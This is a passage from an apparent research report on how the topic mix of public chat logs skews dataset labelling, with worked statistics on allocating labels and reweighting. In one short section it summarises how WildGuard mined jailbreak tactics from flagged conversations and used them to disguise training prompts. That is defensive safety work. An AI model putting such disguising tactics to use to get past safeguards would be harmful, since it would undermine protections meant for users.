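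A cleaner comparison is possible because WildChat-4.8M ends in July 2025, the month the Rutgers panel begins. Researchers with access to both would first have to remove WildChat's scripted conversations. They could then run one classifier on the American conversations from that month in both datasets. This would remove the differences in date, country and classification, leaving the differences between the two groups of people and between the services they used.

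## What the skews do to labelling priorities

WildChat's excess of fiction and shortage of travel questions affect labelling only if teams choose what to label according to the log's proportions. Some teams follow those proportions closely, while others draw prompts from the logs and set their own.

### How labelled datasets choose their prompts

A service's early users influenced what got labelled even before public chat logs existed. In 2022 OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT, mainly on prompts from customers trying out earlier models in the Playground. Researchers with no customers of their own now take prompts from the public datasets WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT.

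*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents how Ai2 trained a family of open models, used 100,000 prompts from WildChat's GPT-4 conversations in each of two training stages, making up 11% of the prompts in one and 24% in the other. The team rejected ShareGPT because the people who shared those conversations had not agreed to their use in training. Legal risk therefore decided the choice between the two datasets, and the stated reasons did not include how well either one represented ordinary use.

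The multilingual part of NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of labels following a log. The dataset contains 40,476 samples in which people compared two answers to the same prompt. Wang, Zeng and colleagues took 8,063 non-English prompts from ShareGPT and kept each language's share the same as in that log, so 30.2% were Chinese, 10.1% Spanish and 5.6% Portuguese. Arabic is not among the 13 languages, although OpenAI lists it with Spanish and Portuguese as the leading languages on ChatGPT after English.

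Those shares also depend on which copy of ShareGPT a team downloads. In the copy that Zhao and colleagues counted, French is ten times as common as Chinese, and Russian is almost absent. In NVIDIA's sample, Chinese is three times as common as French, and Russian makes up 6%. Someone probably filtered one of the copies by language.

For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA deliberately avoided labelling topics in proportion to how often they appear in the log. It took over 95% of the prompts from ShareGPT, used software to sort them into about 1,000 topics, and drew equally from each, so a topic with 5,000 prompts gets no more labels than one with 50. The log still has some influence, because the software forms the topics from the prompts themselves. A log full of fiction might produce 200 topics about fiction and one about car repair.

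Wang and colleagues removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English because their American labellers couldn't judge them. They also added some private prompts for summarising documents and extracting information, tasks that businesses need and ShareGPT probably lacks.

Test sets usually have quotas. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished ones from WildChat's visitors. The team chose six domains, such as factuality and maths, and filled them using classifiers and manual checks. Factuality has 475 prompts, a quarter of the test, whereas Zhao and colleagues' classifier labelled 6.3% of WildChat's English opening messages as factual information.

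Other tests select for difficulty. WildBench describes its tasks as challenging ones from real users. Zheng and colleagues built Arena-Hard-200 from conversations in which visitors compared two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each prompt on how well it would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness, and the team kept the top 200. They wanted prompts such as a request to explain gravity to a ten-year-old. Most simple factual lookups would presumably score too low.

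| Labelled set | Material from public logs | How the team set the proportions |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | over 95% of 10,681 prompts | equal numbers from about 1,000 topics |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, general and science | 23,556 samples | by topic and complexity |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual | 8,063 samples | by each language's share of ShareGPT |
| RewardBench 2 | about 70% of 1,865 prompts | quotas for six domains |
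| Tülu 3, first stage | 100,000 of 939,344 prompts | experiments with different mixes |

The choice of prompts for a benchmark also affects later tools. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2, which includes prompts from WildChat, both to develop and to test instructions for automatic judges. The questions that WildChat's visitors asked by 2025 therefore still influence judges in 2026.

A newer approach takes its labels from users' own reactions, so there is no labelling budget to allocate. WildFeedback, which Hicke and Tomlinson list among the uses of WildChat, takes this approach. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback from real conversations, without paid labellers, and its models with 4 or 8 billion parameters beat some with 70 billion.

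Users react to only some bad answers. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* found a failure in 63% of its 100,000 WildChat conversations, and in 79% of those cases the user gave no sign of noticing. Among the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with failures that users noticed, presumably because code that doesn't run is easy to notice. Labels based on reactions would therefore lean towards code even more than the log does. They could also mark a bad answer as good, for example when a user thanks the chatbot for wrong advice about a medicine.

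### Dividing 10,000 labels

Suppose a team has 10,000 labels and wants to improve an assistant whose traffic resembles Bing Copilot's. The table divides the labels among subjects, first using the shares for WildChat's occasional users and then the shares for Copilot's.

| Subject | Labels by WildChat's shares | Labels by Copilot's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 2,160 | 350 |
| Programming | 1,450 | 510 |
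| Business and finance | 640 | 920 |
| Health and medicine | 470 | 650 |
| Computers and electronics | 290 | 950 |
| Home and auto | 120 | 490 |
| Food and drink | 90 | 260 |
| Travel | 60 | 320 |

About 3,200 of the 10,000 labels go to the wrong subjects. This hurts under-labelled subjects more than it helps over-labelled ones, because each additional label on a subject improves precision less than the one before. If one answer in ten is bad, having 60 travel labels instead of 320 widens the margin of error on that rate from ±3.3 to ±7.6 percentage points. For creative writing, having 2,160 labels instead of 350 narrows the margin only from ±3.1 to ±1.3 points.

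The difference in label counts also matters for rare failures. A team that finds no bad answers in $n$ labels can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Finding none in 60 travel labels rules out rates above 5%, and finding none in 320 rules out rates above 1%.

A larger labelling budget reduces the problem. If 100,000 labels were allocated according to WildChat's shares, travel would get 600, more than it would get from a correct allocation of 10,000. Wrong proportions matter most when labels are expensive and few, such as when people with degrees or work experience in a field have to judge the answers.

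### Fact-checking

The mismatch is larger when the team divides labels by what users want. If a team checked 10,000 answers for truthfulness, split by the shares at the end of Hicke and Tomlinson's study periods, 4,920 would be simple factual lookups with Copilot's mix and 1,660 with WildChat's. Generated or edited text would take 1,160 labels with Copilot's mix and 5,530 with WildChat's, and much of that text is fiction, which has little to check.

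Factual questions need such checks because users often can't verify the answers themselves. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* describes a "confidence trap", in which the chatbot confidently states something false and the user accepts it. This failure was associated with subjects that involve factual knowledge.

Much of the threefold shortage of lookups may be specific to the comparison with Copilot, which people used as a search engine. In OpenAI's 2025 figures, seeking information made up 21.3% of ChatGPT messages, not far above the 16.6% for lookups in WildChat, and OpenAI's category also includes recipes and shopping.

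By broader measures, WildChat still has a shortage of questions. Ma and colleagues found that asking was only about a third as common among WildChat's Australian users as on ChatGPT worldwide. If the team divided 10,000 labels according to the Rutgers panel's topic shares, health questions would get about 1,000, more than twice as many as under WildChat's shares. If ChatGPT is the target, the team should worry less about trivia and more about questions from people deciding what to do.

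Labellers can also catch false statements in answers to requests that aren't factual lookups. HelpSteer2's labellers rated every answer for correctness, whatever the prompt, and these ratings correlated at 0.94 with their helpfulness ratings. Hicke and Tomlinson's scheme counts a request for an essay on the French Revolution as text generation, but the essay may contain 30 checkable claims. The number of lookups in a log is therefore only a rough guide to how much a model would learn about facts from its labels.

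RewardBench 2 sets a quota for factual questions, but their subjects depend on what WildChat's users asked about. The checking method may narrow the range of subjects further. Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each answer and kept the label only if both agreed, with spot checks by people. The models seem most likely to disagree on answers about obscure facts, which would then be dropped.

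### Safety labels

A team that labels a random sample of flagged conversations will mostly read sexual content. In 10,000 flagged conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 6,240 would include sexual content and about 160 would include self-harm. In 10,000 flagged user messages from WildChat, about 8,850 would be sexual and fewer than 100 would concern self-harm. If a model answered 5% of self-harm messages badly, the WildChat sample would yield at most about five bad answers, too few to learn much about what goes wrong.

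Zheng and colleagues avoided this by taking equal numbers from each category to train their moderation model. Training raised the model's score from 0.35 to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71, on a measure that combines missed and mistaken flags and has a maximum of 1. But the test had only about 20 conversations per category, so it gives little idea of how well the model recognised self-harm.

Their test of resistance to jailbreak prompts had no such quotas. It consists of 50 conversations, the top five attempts on each of ten models. If these have the same mix as flagged conversations in general, about 31 include sexual content and at most one or two concern self-harm. GPT-4 produced flagged text for 34% of the 50 conversations and Alpaca for 74%. A model could do well on such a test by refusing erotic stories and still give dangerous answers to someone in distress.

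*ExpGuard* (2026), which covers moderation in specialised fields, used OpenAI's classifier to draw sets balanced between harmful and harmless prompts, with 5,345 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,680 from WildChat. The harmful half of such a set will still be mostly sexual unless someone also balances the kinds of harm.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) relied much less on real prompts. It defined 13 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and misinformation, and used models to write most of the prompts. Only 1,888 of its 86,759 training items are prompts from the two logs.

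The logs also influenced that dataset through its jailbreak tactics. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract tactics from flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, then disguised model-written prompts with random combinations of two to seven tactics. By their counts, about 40,000 of the training items, or 47%, contain these disguised prompts. If people mainly used the original tactics to get explicit stories, role play may be overrepresented among them, and someone seeking help with fraud could use different tactics.

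### The argument in four steps

The concern about public logs and labels amounts to the following argument:

1. The mix of questions in public logs differs from the mix in commercial traffic.
2. People divide their labels in proportion to the logs.
3. Models improve mainly on the kinds of question that get labels.
4. Models therefore give worse answers to the questions that ordinary users ask most.

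The difference in mix is well established for WildChat and Copilot. The evidence is less direct for ChatGPT and for the other two logs.

Labels only partly follow the logs. They do in random samples and for the languages in HelpSteer3-Preference, but not for the main categories of RewardBench 2 and WildGuard, where the designers chose the numbers. Even there, labels tend to follow the logs within each category. For example, Malik and colleagues decided that 183 prompts would be about maths, but they had to choose from the maths questions that WildChat's users had asked.

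The skews affect labelling priorities mostly for people outside the large AI companies. OpenAI can take prompts from ChatGPT and doesn't need to copy WildChat's proportions. The teams that depend on public logs train open models or test other people's. Copilot's traffic may not be the right target for an open model. If the model's users are mostly developers who run it on their own machines, WildChat's large share of programming could be closer to their needs than Copilot's share.

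A test with few travel questions will miss bad travel advice however the model was trained. In training data, how much such a gap matters depends on whether labels on one kind of question improve answers to others.

### Do labels on one kind of question help with others?

Some early experiments suggest that the source of the prompts hardly matters. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 45,000 LMSYS conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and compared it with a version of Vicuna trained on ShareGPT. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the two scored 6.03 and 6.17, while Llama-2-7B scored 3.95 before this training. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, they scored 47.7% and 49.8%. The LMSYS model scored nearly as well as Vicuna with less than a tenth as much training text.

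Zheng and colleagues conclude that the two logs have prompts of similar quality. That doesn't show that a log's mix of subjects is harmless, because the two logs may have the same gaps and neither test includes questions about problems like a broken boiler. The LMSYS conversations may also include questions from both tests, which would inflate the scores of the model trained on them.

Zhao and colleagues' own experiment fits the third step of the argument better. They trained the same base model on WildChat, and it scored 6.35 on MT-Bench, slightly ahead of Vicuna's 6.13. It did well in role play and coding and worse at extracting information from a text. WildChat has a great deal of fiction and a fair amount of code, so one would expect this pattern if training helps most on the kinds of task with the most data. However, MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so a few unusual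 grades could produce the same pattern.

In a larger comparison, *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two open models on 10,000 random WildChat conversations and, separately, on 10,000 random items from OpenHermes 2.5, a mostly machine-written dataset. They repeated each draw five times and tested the models on reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and following instructions. Qwen2-7B averaged 59.2 with WildChat and 58.1 with OpenHermes, while Llama3-8B averaged 53.4 and 53.0. These averages are close, but they can hide larger differences on individual tests.

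Training on all of the data gave a different result for Llama3-8B. It scored 73.2% on school maths problems after OpenHermes and 56.9% after WildChat, hardly better than its 55.1% before training. On the other tests, the two versions were within about a point of each other. OpenHermes includes collections of maths problems and is also more than twice the size of the English part of WildChat that Xia and colleagues used. Qwen2-7B was already good at maths and reached about 80% with either dataset. So a shortage of one kind of question seems to matter most when the model starts out weak at it.

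Narrow selection can make a model worse. One rule Xia and colleagues tested favours long answers to simple instructions. Training Qwen2-7B on 10,000 OpenHermes items chosen by this rule lowered its maths score from 72.4% to 55.0%. When they applied the rule within each group of similar items, so that every kind was included, the score was 81.1%.

Reward models provide some evidence of transfer in the other direction. Wang and colleagues tried to remove all code from HelpSteer2, yet a version of Llama 3 70B trained on it picked the better answer in 90.7% of cases in the reasoning category of the original RewardBench, which covers maths and code. But NVIDIA's later paper on HelpSteer3 points out that the right and wrong answers to maths problems in that test were formatted differently, so a model could pick many of the right ones by their layout.

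*Tulu 3* reports that prompts aimed at a particular skill helped improve that skill, while real conversations such as WildChat's were important for general chat. This is consistent with most of the results above. HelpSteer3-Preference also suggests that specialist data helps. NVIDIA added specialist labels on science, code and other languages, and its best reward model beat previous ones by about ten percentage points on a harder test. But the dataset was also almost four times as large as HelpSteer2, so the specialist labels may explain only part of the improvement.

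Badly placed labels are also likely to do less harm with newer models, which fail less often. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,000 single-message prompts from WildChat. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers, including its own, so its verdicts may be somewhat generous, but the fall is large. It came from general improvements in the models, so answers to travel questions have probably improved at least somewhat too.

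It is therefore plausible that open models give ordinary users worse answers on particular skills, but the general claim that ordinary users get worse answers is weak. No experiment described here tested it directly by training one model on WildChat's mix and another on Copilot's, then comparing their advice on travel, cars or illness.

### Hard questions and dangerous ones

Many people who build datasets would object to allocating labels in proportion to traffic. Most everyday questions are easy for current models, and the thousandth label on a recipe request adds almost nothing. On this view, labels should go where models fail or where failure does the most harm, and WildChat's surplus of code may be an advantage.

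The objection is right that copying the traffic's proportions is usually wasteful. Survey statisticians reached the same conclusion long ago. Suppose a team wants to estimate how often an assistant fails across all its traffic. It labels $n_k$ answers in category $k$, finds the failure rate there, and averages the rates using each category's true share $p_k$. Write $\sigma_k$ for how much the labels vary within the category. The estimate is most precise when

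$$n_k = n\,\frac{p_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_j p_j\,\sigma_j}.$$

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. When each label is either good or bad, $\sigma_k$ is $\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$, where $r_k$ is the failure rate. That formula gives 0.5 when half of the answers fail and 0.14 when 2% do, so hard categories get more labels than their share of traffic and easy ones get fewer.

Suppose a team has 1,000 fact-checking labels to split between health and creative writing, and the chatbot makes a factual error in 20% of health answers and 2% of creative ones. The formula still contains $p_k$, each subject's share of conversations, so the best split depends on whether the team takes those shares from a public dataset or from commercial traffic.

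| Rule | Health labels with WildChat's shares | Health labels with Copilot's shares |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to share | 179 | 650 |
| Share times variability | 383 | 841 |

Neyman allocation moves labels towards health in both columns. But if the team uses WildChat's shares, the ratio of health labels to creative-writing labels is too low by a factor of 8.5 under both rules. A pilot round of labelling can measure how often answers fail in each category, but not how common the category is among an assistant's users.

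Weighting by harm works in a similar way. If one bad answer in category $k$ does damage $h_k$, the category's expected harm is $p_k r_k h_k$, its share of traffic times its failure rate times that damage. Labelling in proportion to $p_k h_k \sigma_k$ gives the most precise estimate of the total harm. Suppose a bad answer about self-harm does 100 times as much damage as a bad answer to a sexual request, and the two categories are equally variable. With WildChat's shares of user messages, 0.05% and 5.93%, self-harm should get 46% of the labels. With shares of 0.1% and 1% on another assistant, it should get 91%.

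Teams may also have to allow for cost, since a doctor's label costs more than a student's. The standard rule divides each category's number of labels by the square root of the price per label. If health labels cost four times as much as others, health should get half as many labels, relative to the rest, as it would if prices were equal. The formula still depends on each category's true share.

A team can ignore each category's share of traffic if it wants every category to meet a minimum standard, however few people use it. Showing that a category's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 labels with no failures, whether the category is 0.1% of traffic or 20%. Doing this for all 30 of Hicke and Tomlinson's subjects would take 9,000 of the 10,000 labels.

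Each task's share of traffic matters again once someone combines the results into one score. RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, which puts the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ahead of LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, 84.1% to 82.1%. On factuality, LMUnit leads 87.2% to 84.6%. It would also lead overall if factuality counted for more than about 53% of the score and the other domains split the rest equally. Lookups made up 62% of Copilot's traffic in April 2024 and 49% in September, so a team that weighted factuality by that share might have picked LMUnit in April and Skywork in September.

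Labels can be allocated using approximate traffic shares, but large errors in those shares waste many labels. If every subject is equally variable and the team weights its results by Copilot's true shares at the end, 10,000 labels allocated by WildChat's shares give as precise an overall failure rate as about 5,600 allocated by Copilot's. That wastes over two fifths of the labelling budget. If the only error is that the team believes health is 8% of traffic when it is 10%, the waste is only about half a percent.

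## How far the skew can be corrected

A team that has only a public log can correct the log's mix of subjects if a company publishes the share of each subject in its own traffic. The correction brings the mix close to the company's but makes estimates somewhat less precise. It can't change what people asked within a subject, or add kinds of conversation that the log never contained.

### Calculating the weights

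The team starts by classifying the log the way the company classified its traffic, with the same categories, prompt and unit. Outsiders can do this for ChatGPT because OpenAI has published its prompts and invites researchers to download its usage figures. The team then divides each category's published share $p_k$ by its share of the log $q_k$:

$$w_k = \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

An importance weight is a category's share of the target traffic divided by its share of the public dataset. Multiplying each item by its category's weight makes the category count as much as it does in the target traffic. Travel has a 3.2% share among Copilot's occasional users and a 0.6% share among WildChat's, so its weight is about 5.3. Creative writing's shares are 3.5% and 21.6%, so its weight is about 0.16. Rounding makes the weights of small categories less precise. The 0.6% could be anything from 0.55% to 0.65%,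 and with rounding in the 3.2% as well, travel's weight could be between 4.8 and 5.9.

Suppose labellers find bad answers in 4% of creative-writing conversations, 10% of programming conversations and 15% of all others. With WildChat's mix, the overall rate is 11.9%. The weights raise it to 14.4% because they reduce the share of creative-writing and programming conversations.

Hicke and Tomlinson averaged each user's conversations within each day, then averaged across that user's days, then across users. To match their shares, a team would need to pick a user at random, then one of that user's active days, then a conversation from that day. Picking conversations at random from the whole pool would give heavy users more influence than they have in the published figures.

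A team that hasn't started labelling can use the published shares as quotas instead. Out of 10,000 labels, 320 would go to travel. Finding 320 travel prompts at a rate of 0.6% means classifying about 53,000 conversations, which software can do at little expense. Unless labels have already been collected at random, quotas are better than weights because they give each subject enough labels from the start.

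### What the weights cost in precision

Weighting makes an estimate less precise because a few items come to carry much of it. The usual measure of this loss is a design effect named after the statistician Leslie Kish. The formula in *weightflow* (2026), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, amounts to dividing the mean of the squared weights by the square of the mean weight:

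$$D = \frac{\overline{w^2}}{\bar{w}^2}.$$

When every item in a category has the same weight, the design effect $D$ is $\sum_k p_k^2/q_k$, as Hadfield and Konya (2026) point out for surveys in *The Global Representativeness Index*. Dividing the number of items by $D$ gives the effective sample size.

With only three groups (creative writing, programming and everything else), the sum for WildChat and Copilot's occasional users is

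$$\frac{0.035^2}{0.216} + \frac{0.051^2}{0.145} + \frac{0.914^2}{0.639} \approx 1.33,$$

so the sample keeps about 75% of its effective size. With all thirty domains the design effect is 1.78, and the sample keeps about 56%, the same loss as for the 10,000 labels allocated by WildChat's shares. The margin of error is a third wider. That is a small price for removing an error of 18 percentage points in the share of creative writing.

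Most of the loss comes from subjects that WildChat has too little of. The table assumes that labels vary equally within every domain.

| Domain | Weight | Share of Copilot's use | Share of the estimate's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 0.16 | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Programming | 0.35 | 5.1% | 1% |
| Health and medicine | 1.4 | 6.5% | 5% |
| Computers and electronics | 3.3 | 9.5% | 18% |
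| Home and auto | 4.1 | 4.9% | 11% |
| Travel | 5.3 | 3.2% | 10% |

A random sample of 10,000 labelled conversations would include only 470 from the last three domains. Labelling another 470 from those domains would raise the effective sample size from about 5,600 to about 7,000.

Weighting by three groups instead of thirty keeps more precision but leaves more of the skew. About 17% of use would still be in the wrong domain, down from 32%. Some shares would become less accurate. Law and politics, for example, makes up 3.5% of WildChat, close to Copilot's 3.4%, but the weight for "everything else" would raise it to 5.0%.

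*balance* (2023), a paper on another weighting package, explains that Kish's formula also assumes the weights are unrelated to what is being measured. If answers about travel and cars vary in quality more than stories do, the real loss of precision is larger than the formula estimates. The formula also doesn't measure bias. The Facebook survey that Bradley and colleagues examined overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points even after weighting.

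Weighting has a mixed record in surveys whose respondents select themselves. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) compared results from more than 30,000 online panel interviews with 24 figures from high-quality federal surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting, and the best method only reduced it to about 6. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from ±1.8 to ±0.5 points but left the average bias at 6.3 points.

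The choice of weighting variables mattered much more than the statistical method. On questions about political engagement, the unweighted error averaged 22.3 points. Weighting by age, sex, education, race and region reduced it by 2.9 points. Adding variables such as party and voter registration lowered the error to 10.6 points. More complicated methods never reduced the overall average error by more than 0.3 points compared with raking, the simplest method tested.

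Raking adjusts the sample to match one set of published totals, then another, and repeats until it fits both. It suits chat logs because companies usually publish separate totals, for example by topic and by whether a message is for work, without showing how the two combine. A team that weights WildChat only by topic could still have too many requests to produce something and too few questions, which raking on both topic and request type would correct.

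### Where reweighting fails

Even perfect weights correct only the shares. Write $r_k$ for the rate of bad answers in category $k$ of the target traffic, and $r'_k$ for the rate that labellers find using the log's prompts. The error that remains after weighting is

$$\sum_k p_k\,(r'_k - r_k).$$

It is zero if the log's conversations within each category are like the target's, and there are several reasons why they might not be.

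Power users and less experienced users phrase the same request differently. In Copilot's traffic, the classifier rated summarising tasks complete 19.3 percentage points more often for power users than for occasional users, and translation tasks 15.1 points more often. Part of this gap probably reflects clearer requests, since the classifier tended to label vague ones incomplete. A power user with a health question might give their blood test results, age and medicines, while a beginner might type "always tired why". If most health conversations in a dataset are of the detailed kind, giving health more weight mostly adds more detailed requests. Weighting by experience as well would help, but the hashed IP addresses in WildChat don't show how often someone uses other assistants.

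Reweighting can't correct for traffic that is absent from the log, because there are no conversations to weight. A matching category name can hide the gap. WildChat has many conversations about images, but they include requests for text prompts to paste into Midjourney. Giving these conversations more weight wouldn't add any in which a user uploads a photograph of a rash and asks whether it is serious. WildChat also lacks uploaded contracts and spreadsheets.

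People use chatbots differently when they speak than when they type. The donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* treated the chatbot as a companion in 35.2% of spoken exchanges and 13.7% of other exchanges. Text logs are an even poorer record of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Williams and colleagues note that one coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. A prompt such as "fix the failing test" is useless to a labeller without the code it refers to, and a text log can't show whether the model deleted the wrong file during the task.

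Classifier errors distort the results most in categories with large weights. Suppose a classifier labels 600 of 100,000 WildChat conversations as travel, and wrongly gives that label to 3 in every 1,000 conversations about something else. About 300 of the 600 are then not about travel, and each counts 5.3 times after weighting. With the same error rate on Copilot, where 3.2% of conversations have the travel label, only about 9% of those labels would be wrong. The same classifier would therefore produce less accurate travel labels for WildChat than for Copilot. Errors of this size are realistic. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, GPT-4o assigned the right topic in 70% of the conversations that people checked.

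Weighting by broad categories can make estimates of specific uses less accurate. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category includes both tutoring and health advice. Its share on ChatGPT is about twice its share in the log of WildChat's Australian users, so its weight there is about 2. Suppose tutoring makes up 70% of the category in the log and 40% on ChatGPT. Weighting then raises the estimate for tutoring from 10.3% of all use to 20.2%, when the true share on ChatGPT is 11.5%. If health and fitness advice makes up 10% of the category in the log and 30% on ChatGPT, weighting raises its estimate only from 1.5% to 2.9%, when the true share is 8.6%.

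A log's age is the hardest problem to see in its subject shares. A team can weight a log from 2023 to match this year's subjects exactly, but the conversations will still follow the habits of 2023. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, donors followed at least one of the model's suggestions in about 11% of longer conversations before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and in almost 50% by the end of the study period. Today, a chatbot might answer a question about a late parcel and offer to draft a complaint, and the user might accept. An old log has few such exchanges, however much weight its shopping questions get.

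### Other sources of conversations

Pooling the public logs does not correct the skew. Zu warns that none of the three logs in the study is a probability sample and that differences between them reflect how each was collected. WildChat supplies 74% of the pooled conversations, so the pooled results mostly reflect WildChat. Better evidence has to come from conversations collected in other ways, but each of those methods also affects which people are included.

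| Source | What it improves | New selection | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| InVivoGPT | complete ChatGPT histories, including voice | frequent users willing to hand over their chats | published results |
| PRISM | known age, country and education | paid English speakers, mostly steered towards values and controversy | conversations and ratings |
| compar:IA | French prompts and votes | schools, and people trying out models | conversations and votes |
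| Company tests | recent conversations from the real product | users and products the company includes | totals |

*Bowling with ChatGPT* uses InVivoGPT, a dataset of chat histories donated by 300 people, half of whom live in the United States. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a site for paid studies. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the dataset excludes beginners and people who tried ChatGPT briefly and stopped. But the conversations come from the donors' ordinary use, before anyone invited them to a study. Health was the most common topic at 10.1%, almost the same as in the Rutgers panel.

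Relying on people to donate their chat histories strongly filters who ends up in a dataset. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 participants finished and donated their ChatGPT history. When researchers invited those 767 back for a second study, 425 of them, or 15% of the original group, sent their histories.

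*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined who donates their chats among users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. Single people, long-standing users and those who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate. People who used the service intensively or reported higher well-being were less likely to. The study estimated each person's chance of donating and adjusted its analysis accordingly. This adjustment requires survey answers from people who refuse to donate, so it helps to survey everyone before asking for their chats.

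With a recruited panel, researchers choose the participants before collecting any conversations. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models, and collected 8,011 conversations. They matched their British and American samples to simplified census figures for age, sex and ethnicity. PRISM also includes people who rarely or never use chatbots and so would rarely appear in a log. Including them is useful for research on whose values a model should follow, but it is overcoverage in a dataset meant to represent an assistant's traffic.

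PRISM's topics are also a poor guide to traffic. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything, and found that these instructions strongly affected the topics. They also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. Few people would accept an answer that short about a mortgage, so ratings of such answers are weak evidence about ordinary advice.

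French accounts for 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a gap that the French government's arena fills. *compar:IA* reports that the arena had collected more than 600,000 prompts by February 2026, 89% of them in French. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) used a July 2026 release with 641,277 rounds of conversation. But the arena's operators don't ask visitors about themselves, so the data can't be weighted by age or occupation. Science and education make up about 32% of the topics, probably because schools use the arena, and the operators suspect that visitors avoid work and confidential matters because their prompts may become public. The skew toward science and education could grow, since the operators expected more than 1.5 million students to use the arena through a digital-skills programme in 2026.

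Arena votes also contain errors unrelated to who visits the site. When a visitor to compar:IA typed an opening prompt that a model had already answered, the site sometimes showed the stored answer all at once instead of generating a new one gradually. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, compared votes on identical texts and found that an answer won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version incorrect more often. A team that used these votes as truthfulness labels would partly be measuring how the text appeared on screen.

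Companies can avoid most of these problems by testing models on their own traffic and publishing totals. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and recent private conversations predicted failures better than WildChat did. Outsiders still have to rely on the company's choices about which conversations to exclude and which failures to count. They also get no conversations to label, so published totals are more useful for deciding how many conversations of each type to sample than for obtaining them.

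### Cost, consent and privacy

Donated conversations appear to cost very little to collect. InVivoGPT paid donors $2 for a survey and $5 for their conversations, plus up to $5 for other files. At $7 per person, each conversation cost about 1.5 cents. PRISM paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £2 per conversation. Neither figure includes staff time or the recruitment site's fees.

Cost per person is a fairer comparison, because one donor's 460 conversations are much alike. PRISM paid £10.50 per person, and InVivoGPT paid between $7 and $12. PRISM's price includes the participants' ratings, while someone still has to label the donated conversations.

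More complete records are harder to share. InVivoGPT's donors disclosed personal information in 35% of their conversations, and in more than half of those about job searches, drafting emails or mental health. The researchers don't share the data and will delete it within three years of the project's end. compar:IA removes any conversation in which software finds personal data, about 5% of the total. The same rule could remove a third of InvivoGPT's conversations, including most of those about job searches, creating a new skew.

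Removing names from donated histories doesn't remove every privacy risk, because a history can still mention a small town, a rare illness and an employer. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studies what anonymised histories still reveal, using donations from 1,057 people. Donors also write about friends and relatives, who haven't consented. Labelling inside a secure system reduces these risks, but other researchers then can't check the labels. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) assesses health conversations from the four-country donations, which shows that donated histories can support this kind of work, but its donors are a paid convenience sample.

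### A procedure for a labelling team

A team with a public log, a published set of shares and 10,000 labels could proceed as follows.

1. Name the target traffic by product, period and unit, for example messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts in September 2026. Check what the published figures omit. OpenAI's consumer figures leave out its education products, so they would be the wrong yardstick for a school's assistant.
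2. Clean the log to fit that target. For a consumer app, remove scripted conversations and those from countries where the product isn't available. WildChat allows this, but *RAW* notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M has neither user identifiers nor timestamps.
3. Reweight. Run the company's own classification prompts on the log, and have people check the results in the categories with the largest weights. Draw prompts by quota if labelling hasn't begun. Report Kish's effective sample size if it has.
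4. Add prompts for missing kinds. If images and other media make up 8.8% of the target and the log has no suitable examples, set aside 880 labels and collect prompts from volunteers or paid participants. If that is impossible, state that the results cover at most 91.2% of the traffic.
5. Calculate the results under several yardsticks, including the log's own mix, and publish them side by side.

The last step takes little work, because the labels stay the same and only the weights change. It also reveals when the weights target the wrong population, which a design effect cannot show. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who use AI assistants, had a design effect of only 1.13 with its standard weights, and other reasonable weights for AI users gave similar results. Weighting the same answers to match the general population changed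 the estimates by 3.6 percentage points on average. The share of people whose main assistant was ChatGPT fell from 58% to 52%.

When a labelling team compares two assistants, the task mix it uses as a reference can change which one looks better. Assistant A, from the earlier example, gives bad answers in 4% of creative writing conversations, 10% of programming conversations and 15% of everything else. Assistant B's rates are 12%, 16% and 13%.

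| Yardstick | Bad answers, A | Bad answers, B |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, occasional users | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Copilot, occasional users | 14.4% | 13.1% |
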